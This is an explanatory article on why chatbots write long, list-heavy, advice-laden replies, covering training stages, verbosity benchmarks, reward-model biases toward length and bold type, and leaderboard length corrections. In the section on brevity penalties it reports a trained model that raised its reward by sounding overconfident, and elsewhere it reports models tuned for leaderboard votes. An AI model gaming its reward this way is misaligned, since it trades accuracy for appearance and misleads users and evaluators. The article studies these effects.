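# Why chatbots give long, solution-focused replies, and whether the style can be changed for emotional conversations

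## Long and solution-focused replies, and how chatbots are trained to answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on assistant models, which are language models that developers have trained further to answer users' messages. These chatbots often answer at length, in lists or steps, and often offer solutions even to someone who has only described a feeling.

OpenAI's launch page *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 2025) shows how two models replied to the message "I'm going through a tough time after failing a test." The reply from GPT-4o, the older model, was about 260 words long. It opened with a sentence of sympathy, followed by six numbered pieces of advice: work out what went wrong, seek support, speak to the teacher, draw up a study plan, forgive yourself and keep the bigger picture in mind. A closing paragraph pointed to support services. GPT-4.5's reply was about 50 words long.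 It offered sympathy and a reminder that one failed test is no measure of a person, followed by a question about whether the user wanted to talk about what happened or just needed a distraction.

OpenAI chose this example to advertise a model. It shows one reply from each system to one message, so it illustrates the contrast but does not show how common either kind of reply was. Elsewhere on the same page, the newer model, GPT-4.5, still uses a list, answering "What was the first language?" with four labelled bullet points.

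### Four traits in one reply

It is tempting to call the GPT-4o reply "long-winded" and leave it there, but that word runs together at least four things.

One is length, which can be counted. Verbosity is a judgement that a reply is longer than the reader needs, and 260 words may or may not be too many for a given student. List formatting is a matter of layout. In chat windows it usually comes from Markdown, a notation in which a hyphen or a number at the start of a line makes a list item and asterisks make bold text. Step-by-step structure means that the order matters, because later items build on earlier ones. The GPT-4o reply is numbered, but apart from the study plan in item four, which depends on the diagnosis in item one, its items could come in any order. The last feature is unrequested advice. The message contained no question, yet nearly everything in the reply recommends something.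 That makes it a solution-oriented reply, one that mainly offers advice, steps or plans, whether or not the user asked for them.

A reply can have some of these traits without the others. The advice in a numbered list could fill the same space as prose. "Ask your teacher about a retake" is pure advice in six words. A reply could also spend three paragraphs on how failure feels and recommend nothing.

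The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives two pairs of sample replies in his textbook on chatbot training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the first pair, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply is blunt and the other is warm, but both are short, avoid lists, and tell the user to practise and get some rest. In the second pair, the user asks for advice on sleeping better. One reply is a single sentence, and the other has headings, numbered tips and bullets. Measuring a reply's tone, length, formatting or use of advice would reveal little about the other three.

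### From web text to a reply

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A token is a unit of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. Commercial developers publish few details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

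Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and isn't specifically trained to answer it. Lambert gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences. In this case, the further training made the output shorter.

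The list format may come from web text, since software documentation, Stack Overflow answers and many Reddit posts use Markdown. In *The Last Fingerprint*, a small study mainly about em dashes, Freeburg (2026) counted 28 Markdown features in ten samples from a base version of Llama 3.1. Ten samples from one small model are enough to show that the tendency exists before fine-tuning, but not how much of a finished chatbot's formatting it explains. Some base models are also trained on more than web text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and worked reasoning into a late phase of Olmo 3's base training.

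The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate example replies. Because the model learns to reproduce them token by token, it can also pick up their length, layout and readiness to give advice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account, and describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose example replies covered some 13,000 prompts. Later sets are larger and rely less on human writers. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, and according to Lambert most came from other models, including GPT-4o. A new model can therefore pick up an older model's style without anyone having chosen it.

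Developers then collect preference data, which consists of pairs of replies to the same message and a record of which reply a rater preferred. This data reflects raters' tastes, including any length bias, the tendency to favour the longer of two equally good replies. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors were often judging on behalf of someone else, and the researchers acknowledge that a rater may misread what the user wanted. That seems a particular risk with a message like the one about the failed test, because a rater who has not just failed a test may value a full set of suggestions more than the student would.

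The mix of prompts matters too. In the InstructGPT preference data, chat made up 8.4% of customers' prompts, against 45.6% for generating text and 11.2% for brainstorming. One of the paper's sample brainstorming prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, for which a list of suggestions is the right answer. Raters can also rank only the replies they are shown, so if every candidate reply to a sad message is a list of tips, they can't choose a question instead.

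Human raters cannot score the huge number of replies that the next stage needs, so developers train a reward model on the preference data to give any reply a score. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two replies to the same message, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The function r is the reward model's score, which can be positive or negative. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 0.73, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 0.88. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

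The formula follows from assuming that each reply has a positive strength and that A's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of the reply's score gives the sigmoid form. To fit the scores, developers minimise −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so minimising it pushes the scores towards agreement with the rater's choice.

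The formula doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing A. If raters like thorough answers, which tend to be long and bulleted, the reward model may learn to score length or bullets directly. Its single score doesn't show how much each of the four traits contributed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) explains that some newer reward models first write a critique of the reply, then base the score on it. The critique could identify padding, but it could also count padding as a strength.

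The next stage is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 31,000 further prompts and no new human labels. They did not maximise the score alone. For a reply y to a message x, the main part of their objective was

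r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the model gave to it just after supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from that earlier model. The higher β is, the more the model keeps the style of the example replies and the less it picks up the reward model's quirks. The algorithm and its settings are therefore a possible cause of the chatbot's style, separate from the raters' tastes. The finished InstructGPT models could still "give long hedging answers to simple questions", according to the report.

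Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert compares an answer from Tülu 3 before and after this step. When asked what RLHF is, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, the answer was longer and contained three lists with thirteen items in total, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO meant to control length. This example covers only one factual question, so it illustrates changes in length and layout but not in advice-giving.

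Reassurance followed a different course in Olmo 3, with most of the change coming during supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, before the model had seen any preference pairs. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model 1,652 situations in which people might seek advice, and used a second language model to classify the replies. The share that both reassured the person and supported their own judgement was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final model. The exact percentages depend on the classifier, but the share rose under all three that the researchers tried. A reply can also combine reassurance with advice, as GPT-4o's six-point reply did by beginning with "sorry".

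A trait may not originate in the training stage where it first appears. If a model's example replies came from GPT-4o, the new model may have learned the preferences of GPT-4o's raters by imitating those replies, and a comparison of its checkpoints would make fine-tuning look like the cause. Preference training also does not have to lengthen replies. Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the lengths in the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct to encourage concise answers.

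The last influence on a chatbot's style is the system prompt, which is applied after training. It is a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, usually unseen by the user, and the developer can use it to ask for more or less of any of the four traits. Instructions given after training can have a strong effect, at least on layout. When Freeburg told twelve models, in the user's message, to write essays in flowing prose without Markdown, eleven dropped headings, bullets and bold type completely and the twelfth kept only traces.

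The two replies to the failed test cannot be traced to any one of these stages. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF methods like those used for GPT-4o, but also added new supervision techniques, used data derived from smaller models and scaled up pretraining. Any of these might have produced the shorter reply.

### Hidden working and the visible answer

Some assistant models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate working before they answer. For these models, "long output" can mean long working or a long reply. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o was a reasoning model, so hidden working does not explain the difference between their replies.

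*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, distinguishes between a model's internal reasoning, a short summary of it that the provider may release, and the final answer. Under three sets of instructions, the model averaged 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning and 1,000 to 1,300 tokens for the answer. The summary was often empty. The billed total was therefore more than double what a reader would have seen. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, describes a far wider gap, in which several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning preceded a visible answer of a single number.

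Reasoning models usually go through a further kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Ettinger and colleagues found that during this stage the outputs of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, shortened slightly and then slowly grew. Those outputs include the model's working, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so the growth does not mean that the replies became longer.

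## Measurements of answer length and of what the extra words add

Measuring verbosity requires a standard for how long a reply should have been, and researchers have set that standard in several ways.

One way to measure extra length is to compare a model's answer with an expert's. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on legal questions whose expert reference answers average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words, GPT-5.5 wrote about 990, and only GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350, was briefer than the experts. The extra text was mostly headers, background and point-by-point discussion of undisputed matters. In *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026), a study of questions about chip-design code, 65.7% of model answers were redundant, compared with 4.4% of accepted answers. The redundant ones typically gave the right solution and then offered alternatives.

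An expert's answer is not necessarily the shortest adequate one, though, and a layperson may need the background that a lawyer leaves out.

### The shortest adequate answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, set a stricter standard with YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts. For each prompt they wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient. They revised or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing about what that was. For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell". The score for a reply is

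excess = max(0, L − B)

where L is the length of the reply in characters, leaving out Markdown symbols, and B is the length of the baseline. One sample reply gives the freezing point of water in Celsius, adds the Fahrenheit equivalent and mentions the effect of impurities. It runs to 147 characters and scores 146, because the baseline is the single character "0".

The prompts fall into three categories. Sixty are vague or empty messages such as "help" or "42", for which the baseline is a brief acknowledgement or a request to clarify. The other prompts are 126 requests for a single fact and 118 requests for one line of code. The researchers took each model's median excess in each category and averaged the three medians. The table gives the results in characters for eight of the 76 models. An English word takes up about six characters, including the space.

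| Model | Vague message | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
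| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest average excess of all 76 models, and GLM-4.5 had the highest. Newer models tended to write slightly more. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess was 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A single model's excess could also vary widely by type of request. GPT-4o added little to vague messages and factual questions but surrounded a line of code with nearly 400 characters of other text.

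These scores don't measure how much of an ordinary conversation is excess, because Borisov and colleagues chose prompts that need only a short answer. They also queried the models without a system prompt, so the same models may be briefer or wordier in an app. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which collected real conversations, reports that replies were much longer than users' messages and varied widely in length, but these lengths don't show how much of the text the users needed.

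Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed breakdown of the extra words in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*. They gave 12 models factual and procedural questions from five datasets and compared the replies with the datasets' own answers. On questions from Google searches, GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 142 tokens, while the reference answers averaged 27. Two of the researchers then sorted the text of 500 replies, from ten of the models, by what it contributed. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations 11.5% and conversational touches such as "I hope that helps!" about 5%, which leaves roughly 2% for repetition. The core answer's share is probably higher in current chatbots, because small, older models in the Phi-3 and Llama 3 families produced much of the irrelevant text. In replies from the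 GPT models, the core answer made up most of the text.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which covers questions about British government services, counts factual claims rather than words and subtracts the number in the reference answer. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) uses no reference answer. It has a language model shorten each reply in three ways and measures how much the model can remove while keeping the meaning, so the result depends on what that model treats as essential.

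### Verbosity compensation

Models still add some unnecessary words when the user asks for brevity. In *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) told 14 models to answer "as concisely as possible". They define verbosity compensation as giving a response that contains redundant tokens compared with the reference answer, and they liken it to the way people hesitate when unsure.

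The five datasets each contributed 410 to 500 questions with very short answers. Three required the model to find facts in long documents, from research papers of about 4,100 words to whole books and film scripts averaging about 70,000. A fourth placed the relevant passage in the middle of 30 documents. The fifth used exam questions and gave the multiple-choice options only as hints. When the models were wordy, they repeated the question, answered vaguely, listed several candidate answers, or added details or formatting.

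Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate of verbose answers, at 13.62%. The rate was 18.24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 26.47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 29.39% for GPT-4o. The paper's most prominent figure, 50.40% for "GPT-4", is GPT-4o's rate on the books and film scripts alone.

The verbosity rates may be unreliable. In the published version, GPT-3.5 Turbo classified answers as verbose or not, and its labels matched the researchers' on 93 of 100 examples. The preprint, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), describes a much cruder test, which counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. Both versions report the same rates, so it is unclear which test produced them. The highest average, 74.19% for Mistral 7B, also looks like an error, since that model's rates on the five datasets average about 54%.

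Verbose answers were usually worse. On average, the share of the reference answer's words that they contained was 8.57 percentage points lower. The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it was higher for longer answers. For three open models, they used perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the words it wrote.

The study does not establish that uncertainty causes models to pad their answers, because it compared answers that happened to be long with answers that happened to be short. It did not vary a model's certainty about the same question and measure the change in length. A hard question could separately cause both the uncertainty and the length. If the relevant passage is difficult to find, the model may be unsure of the answer and may also have more partial evidence to describe. The researchers also cut documents to fit each model's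 input limit, so in some cases the answer may have been missing altogether.

Answer length also makes a model's uncertainty harder to measure. A longer answer allows more choices of wording, and a model's uncertainty about wording can be high even when its uncertainty about the fact is low. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that length biases both measures of uncertainty and the measures of correctness that researchers use to check them. Perplexity averages over tokens, which should reduce the bias, but Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, improved on measures that already adjusted for length. This suggests that the usual adjustments leave some of the bias in place.

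### Telling models to be brief

Changing the prompt gives stronger evidence than a correlation does. When Poddar and colleagues asked models for only the minimal answer, replies shrank by up to 88% and overlapped more with the reference answers. But the overlap score penalises extra words, so it would rise even if the shorter replies contained no more correct information than the longer ones.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that requiring brief answers raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. That figure comes from four models and 115 problems, although the abstract mentions 31 models and 1,485 problems.

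In the study's first stage, 31 models answered 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. Hakim picked out the 115 problems on which small models (up to 10 billion parameters) outscored large ones (at least 70 billion) by more than five points. In the second stage, seven models answered those 115 under three sets of prompts: standard ones, brief ones (for example, asking for a solution "in under 50 words") and ones that asked for the answer alone. The four larger models got 40.2% right with the standard prompts, 66.5% with the brief ones and 61.7% with the answer alone. Their median output was 197, 78 and 57 tokens respectively. The three small models' score fell from 84.4% with the standard prompts to 81.3% with the brief ones.

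Hakim chose these problems because large models had done badly on them with the standard prompts. Quirks of wording probably caused some of those failures, and almost any new prompt would fix a few. If the brief prompts made no difference on the other 1,370 problems, the gain over the whole set would be about two points. The reversals, in which the large models overtook the small ones, are based on 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems.

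The prompts also changed more than length. In the multiple-choice sets, the standard prompt was just the question and the word "Answer:", and the scoring program marked a reply wrong if it could not find an option letter. With the brief prompt, models were told to give the letter and one sentence of explanation, so some of the gain may come from replies that were easier to score. On reading comprehension, the gap between small and large models did not shrink. Hakim attributes this to elaboration being useful there. But the standard prompt for that set already limited replies to "Yes" or "No", while the "brief" one allowed ten words and required a reason, so the comparison did not really test brevity.

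The evidence still shows that a few large models could solve many problems they had been getting wrong when the prompt asked for a shorter, more definite answer. This is far from showing that current chatbots would be 26 points more accurate if they wrote less.

### When written steps help

Writing more can also help a model, because it does a limited amount of computation for each token but can build on what it has already written. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write down 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and add them, which is easier than producing 408 in one go. Zhang and colleagues accept that long chains of reasoning can help, citing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Hakim also found that large models scored 4.8 points lower with no explanation than with a short one, even on problems selected because these models did badly on them.

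Writing out steps helps only when the problem needs them. Borisov and colleagues describe experiments by Chiang and Lee in which the question already contained the answer. Models trained with RLHF wrote out calculations anyway, and often introduced errors. Even when a problem does need reasoning, some steps are unnecessary. *Verbosity-Aware Rationale Reduction* (2025) reports that removing redundant sentences from the reasoning used for training cut output by 19.87% and improved performance by 7.71% on average, compared with training on the complete reasoning.

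Text that comes after an answer cannot make that answer more accurate unless the model corrects itself. The core answer came at the start of about 81% of the replies that Poddar and colleagues annotated, so most of what followed had to be useful in some other way, perhaps as context. A reasoning model can also work through a problem out of sight and still give a short reply.

Answer length can also correlate with quality without causing it. *Legal Research Bench* found a correlation of about 0.7 between a model's answer length and its accuracy, which it attributes to more capable models tending to write more. GPT-5.5, however, had the second-highest accuracy with some of the shortest answers.

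In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. Trivia needs few written steps, so lost reasoning is not an obvious explanation. The researchers argue that because the model could no longer raise its score by writing more, it did so by sounding confident.

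### From factual questions to emotional conversations

All of these tests measure finished models, so they provide little evidence of where the excess words came from. Borisov and colleagues suspect training on human preferences, as does Hakim. Poddar and colleagues noticed that models from the same family pad their answers in similar ways, which suggests that training matters more than size. None of this evidence separates the effect of the example replies used in training from that of the raters or the reward model.

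The tests also contain almost nothing like the student's message about the failed test. The closest are YapBench's vague messages, such as "help" and "it doesn't work", where the best reply is to ask what is wrong. GPT-4o exceeded the baselines for these messages by a median of about ten words, but it wrote 260 words to the student. A model that replies briefly to a vague message won't necessarily reply briefly to a sad one.

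The definitions of excess also fit emotional conversations badly. "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" might be the most useful sentence in a reply to someone in distress. But it contains no factual claim, so a count of claims would probably leave it out, and YapBench would count nearly every character as excess.

In *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test in which chatbots hold mental-health conversations with simulated users, GPT-5.2's replies were on average about twice as long as those of Claude Opus 4.6 and about 40% longer than GPT-4o's. On YapBench, however, GPT-5.2 was slightly briefer than the previous Opus model and much briefer than GPT-4o. The mental-health figures don't show how much of the extra length was advice.

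## What human raters, reward models and automated judges prefer

Chatbots may write long replies because the people and models that compare replies during training prefer them. Records of past choices are hard to interpret because longer replies often contain more, so a vote for the longer reply may be a vote for its content. An audit avoids this problem by changing only the length or layout of a reply and keeping the content the same, or nearly so. Researchers have run such audits on reward models and on LLM judges, which are language models that grade or compare other models' replies. For human raters, the evidence is mostly records of how they voted.

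### Winning and losing replies

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that when two chatbot replies are compared, the preferred one tends to be longer and more heavily formatted. About 50,000 of the comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a message, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. Another 170,000 came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's reply with a reference reply that GPT-4 wrote.

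| | People's choice | People's reject | GPT-4's choice | GPT-4's reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Replies with a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Replies with bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |

The replies people chose were about 20% longer than the ones they rejected, and the replies GPT-4 chose were 36% longer. But people and GPT-4 judged different replies, so these figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 favors length more than people do. They also don't show that either prefers length itself, because the better models may have written longer replies. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues found that chosen replies also tended to be longer in other preference datasets.

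### The same reply with and without bold type

For a cleaner test, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed one feature from replies that contained it, so each pair of versions differed only in that feature. They made 200 pairs for each of six features and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo and six open models that score or compare replies. A judge with no preference would choose each version about half the time.

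GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. Four of the six open models chose bold type in more than 95% of pairs. Their preferences for lists varied more, from none at all to 93.5%. One of the six, OffsetBias, was another reward model in the test retrained on data meant to remove several known biases. It preferred bold type less strongly than the original did, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

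A list can make a reply easier to follow, so some preference for lists may be sensible. A 95% preference for bold type is harder to justify. People did not judge these matched pairs, so the paper's claim that human evaluators share the "strong biases" is based on the voting records.

The percentages are also a poor measure of how strong a preference is. When two replies are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold type can decide every comparison. Ordinary replies also differ in quality, so the size of the bonus affects how often it changes which reply wins.

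Here is an invented example. Suppose a short answer deserves 0.3 reward points more than a long one for its content, but the reward model gives the long answer 0.6 points for its extra 200 tokens. The long answer then scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted probability that a rater prefers it is

sigmoid(0.3) ≈ 0.57

Without the length bonus, the probability would be about 43%. The bonus turns a slight preference for the better answer into a slight preference for the worse one. Even a slight preference means that a developer who uses this reward model to pick the higher-scoring of the two answers will get the longer, worse one every time.

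### How little biased data is enough

A reward model can learn to prefer certain layouts from very few examples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies scored by GPT-4, and deleted every sample containing the feature they wanted to study. A reward model trained on the remainder showed almost no preference for lists, choosing them in 51% of matched pairs, and a mild preference for bold type, at 57.5%.

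They then added pairs in which only the preferred reply had the feature. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%, and in a separate run the preference for bold type rose to 88%. For lists, even 0.14%, about 100 pairs at most, raised the preference to 71.5%.

The added pairs were the only examples of the feature in the data, because the researchers had removed all the others. In normal preference data, lists appear in both winning and losing replies, so 100 biased pairs would probably matter less. But normal data can also produce the bias. When the researchers left the lists and bold type in UltraFeedback and added nothing, the reward model chose the reply with bold type in 89% of matched pairs and the reply with a list in 92.5%. GPT-4 had supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, so the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences.

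Deleting the offending data works, but the researchers had to discard 57% of the pairs to remove lists and bold type, and the resulting reward model was worse at recognising good replies. They did better by keeping the data and penalising any correlation between the score and the number of bold words or list items. This brought the preferences for lists and bold type down to between 50% and 53%, with little loss of accuracy.

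### The curve relating length to reward

Length is harder to audit than bold type because removing 200 words from a reply changes more than its length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated how reward changes with length across a whole dataset.

They trained reward models on about 30,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's published dataset of human preferences. In the test data, raters had chosen the longer reply in 58% of pairs and the shorter in 40%. The larger reward model matched the raters' choice 80% of the time when they had chosen the longer reply, but only 59% of the time when they had chosen the shorter. It had learned the raters' general preference for longer replies and applied it even to pairs where they had preferred the shorter one.

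The researchers then trained a small second network to predict the reward from the length of the reply and nothing else. Its predictions trace a curve with three parts:

- Up to about 100 tokens, reward rises with length in nearly a straight line.
- Between 100 and 200 tokens, it still rises overall, but more slowly and unevenly.
- Above 200 tokens, there is no clear trend.

On a curve like this, 200 extra tokens would raise the score of a 20-token reply much more than that of a 300-token one. If the curve held for emotional messages, a reply such as "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" would score far below one of 50 words, while going from 50 words to GPT-4o's 260 would add less per word. This is speculation, because the curve was fitted to messages of every kind together. The flat part of the curve may also be unreliable, since most replies in the dataset seem to be short.

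To correct the bias, Zhao and colleagues continued training the reward model with a second term in its penalty:

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |ρ(r, r̂)|

The first term is the usual one. In the second, r̂ is the reward that the small network predicts from length alone, and ρ is the correlation between r̂ and the actual reward r. The term is smallest when the two are uncorrelated. The networks alternate every eight training steps, so that the small one can find any remaining length pattern and the reward model can then unlearn it. Several earlier corrections assumed that every extra token changes the reward by the same amount, but this method doesn't have to because the small network can fit a curve.

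After the correction, the larger reward model agreed with raters 71% of the time when they had chosen the longer reply and 67% when they had chosen the shorter. The correction also reduced the average length of the replies the model picked as the best of eight candidates, from 170 tokens to 146. Overall agreement with the raters dropped from 70.8% to 69.0%. Some drop is to be expected, because raters usually chose the longer reply, so favoring length raises agreement. But the researchers fitted the curve to replies that differed in content as well as length, so the correction may also have removed some credit that the longer replies deserved.

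### Older and newer reward models

Mathematics problems allow a more controlled comparison, because one can lengthen a solution without changing its final answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school-level word problems. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then rewrote the correct solution to be wordier, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

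| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, apparently judged solutions by length alone, favoring longer ones as reward models are usually said to do. It usually chose the correct solution when that solution was much longer, but did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length.

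The four newer models did the reverse, ranking the correct solution above the wrong one more often when it was concise than when it was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked the wrong answer above the verbose correct one 44% of the time, and above the concise correct one 19% of the time. The four models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. The verbose versions may also have been worse in other ways, since a small model wrote them under instructions to pad. A good reward model might reasonably score them lower for that, but not below a wrong answer.

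The reversal only partly extends to other requests. Fein and colleagues also scored 64 replies to each of 512 general prompts and measured the correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt. It was 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models, and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. So three of the four newer models still gave slightly higher scores to longer replies, although these replies also differed in content.

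It is therefore too simple to say that current reward models score long answers higher. If a chatbot trained with one of the newer reward models still rambled through mathematics problems, the cause would probably lie elsewhere, perhaps in the example replies it was trained on. However, all five reward models are open, and nobody outside the companies can run this test on the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

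The effect of adding words also depends on which words are added. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the reward models ranked it above a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The researchers also found small correlations between reward and how closely a reply resembled the writing of particular language models. Reward models may therefore give higher scores to a familiar overall style, of which length is only one part.

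Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B's success rate on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that it had little ability to judge the mathematics. Average accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

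### How public rankings passed the preference on

Developers advertise their models' public rankings, so the preferences of voters and judges can influence a chatbot even if they never enter its training data. A developer who tries several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and releases the one with the most votes is selecting for whatever voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on the site. It also argues that some companies have greater access to the site's data, which lets them tailor their models to the site.

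In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that one of its Llama 4 entries was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is good evidence that at least one company tuned a model for votes. Such tuning would tend to lengthen answers if voters favour long ones, but it could also win votes by changing tone or layout.

By then, both of the best-known rankings had introduced corrections for length. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which estimates how often GPT-4 would have preferred a model's replies if they had been the same length as the reference replies. It does this by fitting a statistical model of GPT-4's choices in which length enters as

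tanh(d / σ)

where d is the difference in length between the two replies and σ is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off towards 1, so a reply that is four standard deviations longer gets almost the same adjustment as one that is two standard deviations longer.

Chatbot Arena's version, called style control, also covers layout. The research group that ran the site explained the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and fits the strengths to the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. Style control adds a term for the differences in style between the two replies:

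P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z lists the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements, and γ gives the weight of each. The length difference is (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), which LMSYS then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token gap count for much more between short replies (0.33 for 40 tokens against 20) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 against 500).

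Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. With a normalised length difference of 1 and everything else equal, the longer reply would win about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists was 0.111, more than three times as high, so most of the apparent appeal of lists seems to come from the greater length of replies that contain them. This is the best evidence here on what people, rather than models, prefer. It suggests that they care less about layout than one might expect from the matched-pair results for GPT-4.

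The correction changed some models' rankings substantially. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

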